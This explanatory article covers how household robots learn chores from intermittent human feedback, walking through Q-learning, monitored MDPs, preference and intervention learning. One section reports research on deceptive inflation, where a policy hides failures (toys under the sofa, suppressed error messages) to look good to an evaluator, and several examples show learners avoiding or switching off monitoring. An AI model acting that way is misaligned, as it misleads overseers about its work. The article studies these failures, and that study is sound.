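# Human feedback as a reward signal for household robots, and the cost of continuous supervision

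## How a robot learns a chore from reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a machine learns by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a number that rates the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher numbers. Researchers have used it to play Go and Atari video games, steer balloons through the stratosphere and control the cooling in data centres, all tasks in which a rating follows every action. A robot that does chores in a home gets ratings less reliably, because they come mostly from the people who live there, who are often busy, out or asleep.

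*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) describes a robot that waters the plants in a home. The owner praises it when it waters a dry plant and scolds it when it floods one that is already wet. When the owner is out, the robot gets no feedback, but the plants still need water.

### States, actions and rewards

At any moment the robot is in some *state*, meaning everything that affects what happens next, including where the robot stands, where the plants are, and how dry each one is. The robot picks an *action*, such as rolling one step to the left or tipping the watering can. The state then changes, and the robot receives a *reward*, a number that measures how good that action was in that state. In Mohammedalamen and Bowling's simulated version, watering a dry plant earns +1, watering a wet one earns −1, and pouring water on bare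 floor earns −0.2. Somebody has to choose these values. Here, watering a wet plant once is penalized as much as pouring water on the floor five times, but an owner with a parquet floor might choose a larger penalty for spills.

A *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state. "If the plant in front of you is dry, water it; otherwise roll on" is a policy, though not a very good one, because it has nothing in it about where to roll. To compare policies, the robot needs to count more than the next reward. It counts the *return*, the sum of all the rewards from now on, with later ones shrunk by a *discount factor* γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

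$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2\, r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the action at step $t$. With γ = 0.9, praise ten steps away counts about 0.35 times as much as the same praise now. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward would count, so crossing the room to reach a dry plant would have no value. Discounting also keeps the sum finite for a chore that never ends. With γ = 0.9, a robot that earned +1 at every step forever would have a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

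The states, the actions, the rule by which one state follows another, the rule for rewards, and γ together make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot reached that state.

The owner only has to say how well the robot did, which demands much less than knowing how to steer a robot arm. Because nobody shows the robot the right action, it has to find good actions by trying them, and some of what it tries will be bad, such as overwatering a plant. A common method is for the robot to take the best action it has found so far most of the time and a random one now and then.

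### One update, with numbers

One of the standard methods is *Q-learning*. The robot keeps an estimate, written $Q(s,a)$, of the return it can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as it can afterwards. After every step it revises the estimate for the action it just took:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[\,r_t + \gamma \max_a Q(s_{t+1},a)\,\right]$$

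The robot keeps most of its old estimate and mixes in a little of a new one. The new estimate, in the square brackets, is the reward the robot has just received plus the discounted value of the best action available in the next state. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how much of the new estimate is mixed in.

Suppose the robot stands at a dry fern and its current estimate for "water" is 0.5. It waters the fern, and the owner praises it, so the reward is +1. The best action in the next state has an estimated value of 2.0, because there are more dry plants nearby. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9:

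- the fresh estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 2.8
- the new value is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.73

The value of watering a dry fern has risen from 0.5 to 0.73. If the robot keeps repeating the step and nothing else changes, the value will approach 2.8.

Praise for an action also raises the value of the moves that lead to it. Suppose the robot is later in the hallway, one step from another dry fern, and rolls forward. Rolling earns a reward of 0, but the best action in the next state is now worth 0.73, so the new estimate for rolling forward is 0 + 0.9 × 0.73, or about 0.66, and the value of that move rises too. In this way, a robot learns to cross a room even though no one has ever praised it for doing so. Errors in the reward spread the same way, so a wrong reward at the fern also distorts decisions in the hallway.

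If the robot tries every action in every state often enough, and the learning rate shrinks on a suitable schedule, the estimates settle on the true values. The robot then only has to take the highest-valued action in each state. This guarantee assumes that the robot receives a reward at every step.

### When no reward arrives

When the robot waters the fern while the owner is out, it has the old estimate, the next state, γ and α, but no reward $r_t$. Researchers write ⊥ for the reward at such a step. Because ⊥ is not a number, the robot can't compute the update.

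As a stopgap, the robot could treat the silence as a 0 or skip the update. The table shows both options, starting from an estimate of 0.5 and a best next value of 2.0.

| What the robot does | Number used as reward | Fresh estimate | Value after one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waters a dry fern, owner watching | +1 | 2.8 | 0.73 |
| Floods a wet fern, owner watching | −1 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| Rolls past a fern, owner watching | 0 | 1.8 | 0.63 |
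| Waters or floods, nobody watching, silence counted as 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.63 |
| Waters or floods, nobody watching, update skipped | none | none | 0.50 |

The fresh estimates are the column to compare, since the values move towards them with repetition. The value of flooding rises slightly even after a scolding because its fresh estimate includes the robot's good prospects at the next plant. With the owner watching, the estimate is 2.8 for watering a dry fern, 0.8 for flooding a wet one, and 1.8 for rolling past either. If the owner gives no feedback and the silence counts as 0, all of these estimates are 1.8, so the robot has no reason to water the dry fern or to avoid flooding the wet one.

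The problem gets worse if the robot can sense whether anyone is home, which is not hard. "Wet fern, owner in" and "wet fern, owner out" are then separate states with separate values, and the robot learns that flooding is penalized only when the owner is in. Skipping the update while the owner is out avoids teaching the robot this, but leaves the values for the empty house wherever they started.

In *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2024), Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues tried both stopgaps on a simulated robot in a small grid, and both left it with a poor policy. Their motivating example is a chore robot that depends on its owner and on sensors around the home for feedback. They insist that the owner's silence is different from a rating of zero, which means that the action was neither good nor bad, because an unrated action may have been very good or very bad. *Model-Based Exploration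 in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) makes the same point with the example of a supervisor who leaves. The robot stops seeing rewards, but its task stays the same because the supervisor would give the same rewards if present.

When nobody has judged a step, the usual remedy is to predict its reward. A *reward model* is a learned function that predicts the reward from a state and an action. The robot fits this model to the steps that somebody judged and uses its predictions in the update on the rest.

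The simplest reward model, which Parisi and colleagues use, is a table of the average reward seen so far for each state and action. If the owner has caught the robot flooding the fern four times and scolded it each time, the average is −1. When the robot floods the fern again in an empty house, it takes the −1 from the table, and the new estimate is 0.8, the same as if the owner had been there. But a table only works for states the robot has met before, and by Mohammedalamen and Bowling's count, a room of ten by ten squares with eight plants has more than 10²¹ states. With that many states, the reward model has to be something like a neural network, which carries ratings over from familiar situations to similar ones.

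### Why a game has a score and a home does not

A video game keeps its score in memory, where a program can read it and use the change in score as the reward. This reward is exact, is available on every frame, and requires no human supervision.

Much of that convenience depends on the learner running on the same computer as the game. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a robot that uses a camera to see the screen and small motors to push a real Atari joystick, built for under $1,000 in parts. John Carmack, a game programmer on the team, described an earlier stage of the project in *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025). Motors and joysticks had failed, and there were delays between seeing and acting, but "surprisingly, the trickiest thing" was reading the score reliably from the camera image. The team had written several score readers and was still worried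 that they would malfunction in front of an audience. It dropped some games because the score was not always visible. *Yars' Revenge* hides it most of the time, and *Berzerk* moves it around the screen.

To avoid reading digits, Javed and colleagues built their own game box, which displays the reward beside the picture as AprilTags, square black-and-white codes designed for cameras. So even for an Atari game, where the reward already exists as a number, getting it to a robot a metre away took special equipment.

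A living room has no built-in score. The nearest thing to one in the plant example is the reading from a moisture probe, which Mohammedalamen and Bowling mention as an alternative to praise. But a probe only measures how wet the soil is. Somebody still has to decide how wet this plant should be, and the probe can't detect that the owner minds the ring of water on the windowsill or would rather the robot left the orchid alone. Many chores depend on preferences like these. A table is clear when the people who eat at it think it is clear, and families disagree about whether a desk is tidy if the papers on it have been put away where their owner can't find them.

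An engineer could try to write the household's wishes down as a formula. Designers of reward functions often do this, usually by trial and error. They write a formula, let the machine learn from it, and adjust the formula according to their own opinion of the resulting behaviour. In a home, the household's opinion is the one that counts. A handwritten reward still depends on human judgement, but an engineer who has never seen the home makes that judgement in advance.

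Javed and colleagues list two established ways to train a robot before delivery, in settings where rewards are plentiful. Engineers can train it in simulation or on recordings of people operating it by hand. Learning directly on the robot is less common. But in their own experiments with Atari set-ups, even small differences between the conditions in which a policy was learned and those in which it was used could hurt performance significantly. Homes differ from one another far more than those set-ups did, which is a reason to expect that a chore robot will still have some learning to do in the home, where rewards are hardest to get.

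### The argument for learning the reward

Parisi and colleagues want a robot that at first needs its owner or the home's sensors to know how well it is doing, but eventually judges its own actions without either. The case for building such a robot has four premises.

1. The household decides what counts as success.
2. Its judgement reaches the robot only sometimes.
3. Making that judgement continuous, with people or with sensors, costs too much.
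4. Judgements the robot has already seen are a good guide to those it has not.

Therefore the robot should learn the reward, by fitting a reward model to the judged steps and relying on it for the others.

Hardly anyone would dispute the premise that owners leave the house. The premise about cost is less secure because it depends on prices and hours, and Mohammedalamen and Bowling assert it only in passing. They say that continuous human feedback is often impractical because people lack the time, and that a sensor for every plant may not be worth the money. If supervision turned out to be cheap, the household could buy it, and a reward model would only add a source of error.

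This approach depends mostly on the assumption that the judgements a robot has seen are a good guide to those it hasn't. If they aren't, a learned reward can be worse than no reward, because the robot would act on ratings that nobody gave or would have given. Parisi and colleagues describe an owner who never sees the robot water the plants but does see it wash the dishes, and scolds it for spilling water at the sink. They leave open whether the robot can work out that a spill beside the plants is just as bad. It seems reasonable to expect that it can, because most people dislike water on the floor wherever it lands. But feedback on washing the dishes can't teach the robot how much water to give each plant.

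This claim is also in some tension with the one about who decides. The reason to ask the household is that an engineer could not have guessed its standards. But the more specific those standards are to a particular orchid or windowsill, the less a judgement about one plant applies to the next.

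## What human feedback tells a robot

Even if the household decides what counts as success, the robot has to infer that decision from key presses, a choice between two videos, a yes or no at the end of an attempt, or the way a person operates its controls. Its learning algorithm has to assume something about how the person arrived at each of these responses. If the assumption is wrong, the robot can learn the wrong behaviour even from people who know exactly what they want.

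### Scores from a button

In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) had people use one key for approval and another for disapproval to train programs that played Tetris or drove a simulated car up a steep hill. Their method, TAMER, learns to predict how strongly the trainer will approve of each action, then takes the action with the highest predicted approval. Unlike Q-learning, it doesn't add up future rewards. Knox and Stone reason that a trainer who approves of a move has already considered where it leads, so the key press is a direct label for the move. When the trainer presses nothing, TAMER skips the update, because the trainer may be distracted or gone.

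Nine people trained programs to play Tetris by giving them feedback, and by the third game the programs cleared about 66 lines on average. Other methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games to do so and had learned almost nothing by the third. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the play any further.

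A key press carries about one bit of information, good or bad, and it arrives late. The simulated car acted roughly every 0.15 seconds, too fast for anyone to rate one action before the next, so Knox and Stone divided the credit for each press among recent actions according to how likely the trainer was to be rating each one. For the car, they assumed a reaction time anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If the trainer presses just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25 per cent, and the two before that get 37.5 per cent each, although the trainer was probably rating only one of them.

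Delay is fairly easy to correct for, at least on average, but people who grade on improvement are harder to deal with. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without stepping on certain squares. They told each participant that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task, and the dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route, and participants rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was +9.8 from people who had watched a bad dog, −18.3 from those with an alright dog and −10.8 from those with a good one. Individual ratings varied widely, but the bad-dog group differed clearly from the other two.

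A reward model that stores the average rating for each state and action would go wrong, because people praise a step early in training and scold the robot for the same step later. The average drifts even though what they want hasn't changed.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose reading the score as an *advantage*, meaning how much better an action is than what the robot currently does:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

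Here $V(s)$ is the average value of the robot's current choices in state $s$. Suppose a robot can carry a full plate in three ways, with values 0, 1 and 2. When it nearly always uses the worst way, $V$ is close to 0 and the middle way has an advantage of +1, so the trainer praises it. Once the robot nearly always uses the best way, $V$ is close to 2 and the middle way has an advantage of −1. The best way then has an advantage of about 0. This fits what earlier studies observed, that trainers give less feedback as the learner improves.

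Their algorithm, COACH, uses these scores to adjust the policy directly. They tried it on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds, while one of the authors pressed buttons for +1, +4 or −1. COACH applied each press to the action taken six steps (about 0.2 seconds) earlier. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned only the three simpler ones and kept forgetting them. After a burst of praise for standing still, one more press of the praise button made the robot drive off, because TAMER treated the single press as a new, lower rating.

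COACH assumes that trainers grade by advantage. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can behave sub-optimally under three styles of feedback, including advantage feedback, and proposed a variant that they proved converges under all three. Both original systems are no longer current, but a robot that learns from praise in 2026 still has to allow for people whose standards change.

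### Choosing between two attempts

One way to avoid a shifting rating scale is to have a person watch two short clips of the robot and pick the better one instead of scoring them. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Christiano and colleagues, set out a method of this kind that developers later used to train language models. The method assumes that the person's choices come from a hidden reward function and is designed to recover that function with as few questions as possible.

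The usual link between rewards and choices is the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) applies it to two clips, σ¹ and σ², by adding up the predicted reward $\hat r$ over each:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)\right)+\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t)\right)}$$

In one clip, the plant-watering robot waters two dry plants and spills once on the floor, for a total of 1 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.8. In the other, it waters a dry plant and floods a wet one, for a total of 0. The probability that the owner prefers the first clip is e^1.8 / (e^1.8 + e^0) = 6.05 / 7.05, or about 86 per cent.

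Training starts from the owner's choices and adjusts $\hat r$ to make them more probable under the formula. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. This penalty is 0.15 if the owner picks the clip with the spill and 1.95 if the owner picks the one with the flood. The reward model changes much more in the second case.

An answer carries at most one bit of information. It shows which of two clips the owner prefers, but not by how much. The size of the gap is estimated from how inconsistent the answers are, using a formula that assumes people waver when two clips are close in reward and hardly ever when they are far apart. If an owner always gives the same answer, the gap could be 10 or 100. Unlimited answers that follow the formula would determine the total reward of every possible attempt up to an added constant, which is enough to determine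 the best policy if all attempts have the same length. If the clips are equally long but real chores aren't, a reward model that overrates every step by 0.5 still fits the answers perfectly, but it gives the robot extra reward for taking longer.

Researchers still collect comparisons for real robots, as in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), but some ask for very few. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a person judged 5 pairs of clips of a robot arm lifting a banana and 10 of it opening a drawer. The algorithm predicted the answers for 2,000 more banana pairs and 3,000 more drawer pairs, and the arm did better than one trained on the human answers alone. Five answers contain at most five bits of information, so nearly all of the banana reward model comes from the algorithm's measure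 of which clips are alike. So few answers may be plenty for lifting a banana, because people hardly disagree about success, but they would be weak evidence of how one family likes its desk arranged.

Other papers use a model instead of asking the household to compare clips. *Robometer* (2026) trains a general reward model on comparisons of robot videos. In *SPEAR*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, to compare two clips. They found that such models often decline to answer when the clips are hard to tell apart.

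### A verdict at the end

Developers also use a cruder signal, a person's verdict on whether the whole attempt succeeded. In *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a two-armed robot practised four tasks, including folding a towel and packing a chain into a box, while an operator stood by to take over. At the end of each attempt, the operator confirmed whether the task was complete. The system used no reward model and trained only on the successful attempts, discarding the rest.

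The 41 attempts kept for one task, inserting a screwdriver bit into a holder, contain 38,839 control steps, or about 950 per attempt. A single "yes" covers every step in an attempt and doesn't show which ones mattered. Some steps may have been bad, because when the operator rescues an attempt that the robot fumbled, the whole attempt still counts as a success. Gu and colleagues record whether the human or the robot was in control at each step. When the robot works alone, they set its policy to imitate the human-controlled steps. They stress that this record isn't a measure of quality, and they acknowledge that keeping only successes may bias the data.

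An operator's verdict of success or failure can also be turned into a reward. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and three universities, describes a humanoid robot that puts bread in a toaster and erases a whiteboard. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward. Success ends the attempt with no further penalty, and failure subtracts another 500. After 200 steps, a successful attempt therefore totals −200 and a failed one −700. The operator supplies only the verdict. The engineers chose to favor speed and defined success, which for the toaster means that the slice is fully inserted in the slot and stable there. A household that also minds a squashed slice can't express that with a yes or no.

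### Taking over the controls

An *intervention*, in which a person takes over the robot's controls to prevent or repair a mistake, carries much more than one bit of information. The takeover suggests that something was going wrong at that moment, and each movement afterwards is an example of what to do instead. HG-DAgger, a widely used method, copies the person's movements as if they were correct, so it needs a skilled supervisor. Another method, RLIF, penalizes whatever the robot was doing just before the takeover, so it needs a supervisor who intervenes promptly.

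In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied how people intervene while a robot is learning. Eight participants, all familiar with operating robots remotely, supervised a simulated arm as it learned three manipulation tasks, for a total of 24 training runs. They watched two camera views and took over with a 3D mouse when the robot seemed to be failing or making no progress. The runs yielded about 200,000 steps, about 40,000 of them under human control. To grade these steps, the researchers trained a strong reference policy for each task and used its value estimates to compare the person's action with the robot's.

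Depending on the participant, the human action was better in 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. On average, corrective actions led to the goal in 3.16 times as many steps as the best available action, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary human demonstrations. In about 30 per cent of the stretches under human control, the robot ended further from the goal than it started.

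The timing of takeovers was also imprecise. Participants took over after progress had stalled for a while, when the robot's individual actions looked about as good as at any other time. An algorithm that penalises the last action before a takeover will therefore often penalise the wrong one. Even the researchers' own model, which predicts a takeover when progress stalls, identified 61 per cent of the real takeover moments in held-out data, and only 17.5 per cent of the moments it flagged were real.

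Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that a robot should treat corrections as hints about where to explore rather than as right answers. Their method gives a small bonus to steps under human control. Value spreads backwards to whatever led up to a reward, so the bonus would also raise the value of the mistake that made the person step in. To prevent this, the method keeps two value estimates, one with the bonus and one without, and lets only the second spread backwards. A two-armed robot that learned this way put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50 per cent of attempts, while the same set-up without the bonus never succeeded.

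The figure of 51.8 to 69.9 per cent calls for some caution because only eight people took part and the mouse gave them limited control of the arm. A more important limitation for home use is that "better" here means reaching the goal in fewer steps, as estimated by a trained network. Someone who slowed the arm to keep a glass away from the table's edge would score badly. The study provides good evidence that people steer robots clumsily, but hardly any evidence about whether they know what they want.

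The clumsiness seems to get worse as robots get more complicated. The operators in *ROVE* wore motion-capture equipment and a headset to control a whole humanoid with dexterous hands, and even skilled ones began a takeover by hesitating or pulling the hands back while they adjusted to the robot's pose. When the team trained a policy on these takeovers with HG-DAgger, it picked up the hesitation and did worse than the starting policy. Their method separates this adjustment period from the recovery that follows and gives more weight to the better outcomes in the data. Over three rounds of practice, success rose from 45 to 80 per cent on the whiteboard task and from 56.7 to 86.7 per cent on the toaster task. These gains are large, but the percentages are rough because each policy had only 20 whiteboard trials and 30 toaster trials.

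### When the owner sees only part of the result

The supervisors in these studies at least watched the robot work. An owner who sees only the tidy living room afterwards doesn't know whether the toys are in their boxes or under the sofa. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed learning from this kind of feedback in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Their evaluator chooses between attempts according to the Bradley-Terry model, but values each one by what the evaluator believes happened. The learning algorithm treats the choices as if they were based on what actually happened. With enough comparisons, it arrives at the policy that looks best to the evaluator.

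Suppose there are ten toys on the floor, each worth 1 to the owner once it is in its box, and the owner will be back in twenty minutes. A robot that puts toys in their boxes has time for eight and leaves two in plain view, so its work is worth 8 and the owner rates it at 8. A robot that sweeps all ten under the sofa has done something worth perhaps 2, because nobody will trip on them. But the owner sees a clear floor and thinks it 90 per cent likely that the toys are in their boxes, so they rate the sweep at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. The owner therefore prefers the sweep, and the reward model learns to score it higher. The owner would prefer the boxing only if they thought the chance of a sweep was above 25 per cent.

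Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The learned policy looks better to the evaluator than the best policy does, and the evaluator overestimates it more. They also describe an opposite failure, *overjustification*, in which the robot gives up real value so that the evaluator won't underestimate it. For example, a robot with a very suspicious owner might leave every toy box open in the middle of the room to show that the toys are inside.

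They prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever the policy that looks best isn't truly best and the truly best one doesn't look best. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate the result in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*: a worse policy can look best only if the evaluator's error favours it by at least as much as its real shortfall. With the toys, the error is 7.2 and the shortfall is 6. This can happen just because the robot repeats what earned approval, without any intention to deceive.

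An algorithm given accurate information about the owner's beliefs could correct for some of this. Lang and colleagues tested the idea on four small simulated cases in which an assistant installs software and can hide error messages or produce unnecessarily long logs. Learning that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found the best policy in three cases, compared with none for ordinary learning, though the researchers attribute one of the three to luck.

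More feedback of the same kind can't remove the remaining ambiguity. If the owner only ever judges clear floors, the robot can learn at most the weighted average of the two possibilities. Values of 10 for boxes and 2 for the sofa give 9.2, but so do 9 for boxes and 11 for the sofa, and in the second case the sofa is the best place for the toys.

Lang and Forré (2025) followed this up in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, which recalls an early experiment in which evaluators sometimes approved of a simulated robot hand that was only in front of a ball, because on video it seemed to be grasping the ball. An algorithm with a model of the evaluators' beliefs could attribute their approval to grasping, which is what they meant to reward. Since nobody holds a belief about every detail of an attempt, Lang and Forré describe beliefs by a few features, such as whether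 the hand has the ball. They prove that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs across all the attempts they judge cover every combination of features that can occur. The work is theoretical, and somebody would still have to build the model of the owner's beliefs, which Lang and Forré suggest doing by adapting large pretrained networks.

Lang and colleagues mention combining many easy judgements based on a partial view with a few that take more effort because they are based on a full view. At home, the owner could occasionally look under the sofa and rate what is there, which would soon settle whether it is worth 2 or 11.

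## Rewards that exist but are not seen

Every action earns a reward, whether or not anyone is watching, but the robot sees only some of these rewards. If the robot leaves toys under the sofa, for example, the owner can rate the result only after looking there, but the toys are there either way. The second premise of the argument, that the household's judgement reaches the robot only sometimes, depends on this difference between what an action is worth and what the robot finds out about it.

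The reward for an unwatched action is whatever the owner would have given if they had been there. That is clear enough when the robot floods a fern, but less clear when the owner has no settled opinion, for example about whether the robot should turn the orchid towards the window. The formal work on unseen rewards assumes that every unwatched action has a definite reward.

### The monitored MDP

Parisi and colleagues express the premise as a *monitored Markov decision process*, or Mon-MDP, with two processes running side by side. The *environment* is an ordinary MDP that describes the chore: where the robot is, how wet the plants are and what each action does. The *monitor*, such as an owner or a sensor, determines whether the robot sees its reward. It has its own states (the owner is in or out, the sensor's battery is full or flat), actions (ask for a rating or don't) and rewards.

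With E for the environment and M for the monitor, each step goes as follows:

1. The robot sees both states, $s^E$ and $s^M$, and chooses an action for each, $a^E$ and $a^M$.
2. The environment generates a reward $r^E$, which depends only on $s^E$ and $a^E$.
3. The monitor shows the robot an *observed reward* $\hat r^E$, which depends on $r^E$, $s^M$ and $a^M$ and may be ⊥.
4. The monitor also generates a reward of its own, $r^M$, which depends on $s^M$ and $a^M$. The robot always sees this one.
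5. Both states change. The monitor's next state can depend on what the robot did in the room as well as on the monitor itself.

The robot's goal is to maximise the discounted sum of both rewards:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\left(r^E_t + r^M_t\right)$$

The sum uses the real reward $r^E$, not the observed one, so rewards that the robot never observes still count in full. Suppose the robot waters a dry fern, which is worth +1, and messages the owner for a rating, which subtracts 0.2 because it interrupts them. The robot observes the +1, and its total is 0.8. If it waters the fern without asking, it observes ⊥, and its total is 1. A robot that already knows the chore therefore does best by never asking, but one that is still learning the chore needs to ask for ratings.

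Monitor rewards are usually negative, though the definition doesn't require this. The robot also doesn't always have a way to ask for feedback. It may have to move within range of a sensor that happens to be switched on, or wait for the owner to come home.

The robot's actions in the room can change what the monitor shows it, but nothing about the monitor can change the reward $r^E$. For example, a spill is equally bad whether or not the owner is home.

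This rule needs some care in a real home, where the owner's presence can change the reward itself. For example, vacuuming while the owner is on a phone call is worse than vacuuming an empty flat. The model can handle this if the designer includes the owner's whereabouts in the environment state as well. Otherwise, the robot will treat the two cases the same and may vacuum during phone calls.

### The spill that dries

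Parisi and colleagues illustrate the rule with a robot that spills water while the owner, who would have scolded it, is out. A more familiar model would treat this as a *delayed reward*, where the reward is zero at the time of the spill and the scolding comes when the owner returns and finds the floor wet.

Reinforcement learning can work with some delayed rewards, as when a chess program learns from a result that comes dozens of moves after the mistake. But the owner's reaction may depend on things that happened hours ago, and rewards in an MDP can depend only on the present state and action. The state would therefore have to record everything the owner might complain about. The robot would also have to work out which of the thousands of actions it took that afternoon caused the scolding.

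A bigger problem is that the water may dry before the owner gets home. The owner then never scolds the robot, and in the delayed-reward model the spill carries no penalty. A robot that learned perfectly from this reward would be careless whenever a spill had time to dry, or would spill only in corners where the owner wouldn't notice. In a Mon-MDP, the penalty applies as soon as the spill happens, even though the robot doesn't see it.

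The reward for a spill that leaves no trace should depend on how the owner feels about water on the floor. Some owners would consider such a spill harmless, and for them its environment reward is zero. But in the delayed-reward model, the reward depends on when the owner happens to come home.

The designer could instead use a single large state that covers both the chore and the owner's whereabouts. But such a model has no built-in link between a spill when the owner is home and the same spill when the owner is out. The designer would have to build that link into the way the robot generalises, which Parisi and colleagues consider a separate challenge. A separate monitor makes the link automatic, because the environment reward $r^E$ does not depend on the monitor state $s^M$.

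Keeping the monitor separate has practical advantages too. The robot can try unfamiliar actions while the owner is home to rate them and stick to familiar ones otherwise. If the household assigns a new chore, the robot can keep what it has learned about the owner's hours. A designer can also program in the monitor's behaviour, such as the owner's work schedule, and let the robot learn the chore.

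### Similar problems

Unseen rewards differ from *sparse* rewards, which are almost always 0. A program that learns a board game from wins and losses sees a reward of 0 on nearly every move, and 0 is the true reward for those moves. Researchers often give such programs bonuses for reaching unfamiliar states. These bonuses might also get a household robot to explore, but they can't replace the missing reward, because a state's novelty doesn't show whether the owner would like it. *Beyond Optimism* (2024), a follow-up by Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, draws the same distinction and gives an example in which a button turns monitoring on but brings a penalty. The best policy in that example is to walk to the rewarding cell with monitoring off and collect a reward that the robot never sees.

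In a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, the learner can't fully see the state. A robot with a blurry camera, for example, may not be able to tell a wet fern from a dry one. In a Mon-MDP, the robot can see where it is and that the fern is wet, but it isn't told whether flooding the fern was good or bad. *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (Ryabchenko and Mou, 2025) studies a case in which the full state appears only at random moments, with a probability that depends on the action. The learner therefore commits to a sequence of actions to follow until it next sees the state. A robot that is missing only its reward can instead choose each action based on what it currently sees.

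A reward can formally be included among a POMDP's observations. But in a 2025 master's thesis on Mon-MDPs, Kazemipour reports finding no POMDP study of unobserved rewards. A home robot could easily face both partly hidden states and unobserved rewards, and Parisi and colleagues note that POMDPs and Mon-MDPs can be combined.

The closest relative of the monitored Markov decision process (Mon-MDP) is *active reinforcement learning*, in which the learner accepts a penalty to see its reward. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* points out that the reward is always available there if the learner accepts the penalty. The learner only chooses whether to ask, the penalty is constant, and the answer is accurate. A robot's owner, however, may ignore the request, answer carelessly, or be more annoyed by a request at midnight than by one at noon. A Mon-MDP can include all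 of this, and active reinforcement learning is the special case with a single reliable "ask" action.

*Partial monitoring* is an older theory of choosing without seeing the exact payoff, for example among slot machines that don't always display their payouts. It deals with repeated choices that don't affect the choices the learner faces next. As far as they know, Parisi and colleagues were the first to extend it to sequences of actions with lasting effects.

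### Asking only when the news is good

Parisi and colleagues use an example with three states, A, B and C, to show how badly a robot can misread ⊥. The robot moves back and forth between neighbouring states. One of the two moves between A and B has a reward of −10 and the other has a reward of 2. The two moves between B and C have rewards of −1 and 1. On every move, the robot can ask to see the reward without penalty, or not ask and see ⊥.

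A round trip between A and B gives a total reward of −8, and one between B and C gives 0. If γ is high enough for the robot to look beyond the next move, the robot should shuttle between B and C.

Now suppose the robot counts ⊥ as 0. Moving and asking is a different action from moving without asking, and Q-learning keeps a separate value for each. On the move that costs 10, asking brings −10 and not asking brings an apparent 0, so the robot learns not to ask. On the move that earns 2, asking brings 2 and not asking brings 0, so it learns to ask. The robot ends up on the loop that looks best and is in fact the worst:

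| Round trip | Real total | Apparent total if ⊥ counts as 0 | Total if the monitor clips rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −10 + 2 = −8 | 0 + 2 = 2 | −1 + 1 = 0 |
| B and C | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | −1 + 1 = 0 |

The last column shows a different fault. Reinforcement learning systems commonly clip rewards to the range from −1 to 1. If the monitor did this, the robot would see the same rewards in both loops, even if it asked on every move.

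### Five rules on a small grid

To compare ways of handling ⊥, Parisi and colleagues ran five variants of Q-learning on a grid of three by three cells. The robot starts in the top-left cell and moves left, right, up or down. It earns +1 for reaching the goal, which ends the attempt, and an attempt also ends after 50 steps. They used three tasks:

- In *Simple*, the robot can ask to see its reward on any step, at a cost of 0.2.
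- *Penalty* is the same except that stepping on certain cells costs 10.
- *Button* has the penalty cells but no way to ask. The robot switches monitoring on or off by moving down in the bottom-right cell, where there is a button, and every step with monitoring on costs 0.2. Whether monitoring is on at the start is random.

Since monitoring always reduces the robot's total reward, the best policy in *Simple* and *Penalty* is to reach the goal safely without ever asking for it. In *Button*, the robot should also switch monitoring off on the way if it is on. Parisi and colleagues trained each variant 100 times for 10,000 steps, and each variant arrived at the same policy every time.

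| How the robot handles ⊥ | Simple | Penalty | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts it as 0 | Pays to see the reward at the goal | Walks over penalty cells without asking | Presses the button, doesn't avoid penalty cells, then goes to the goal |
| Skips the update | Pays on every step | Pays on every step | Reaches the goal if monitoring is on, moves at random if it is off |
| Two value functions, used jointly | Best policy | Best policy | Walks into the wall in the top-left cell if monitoring is on |
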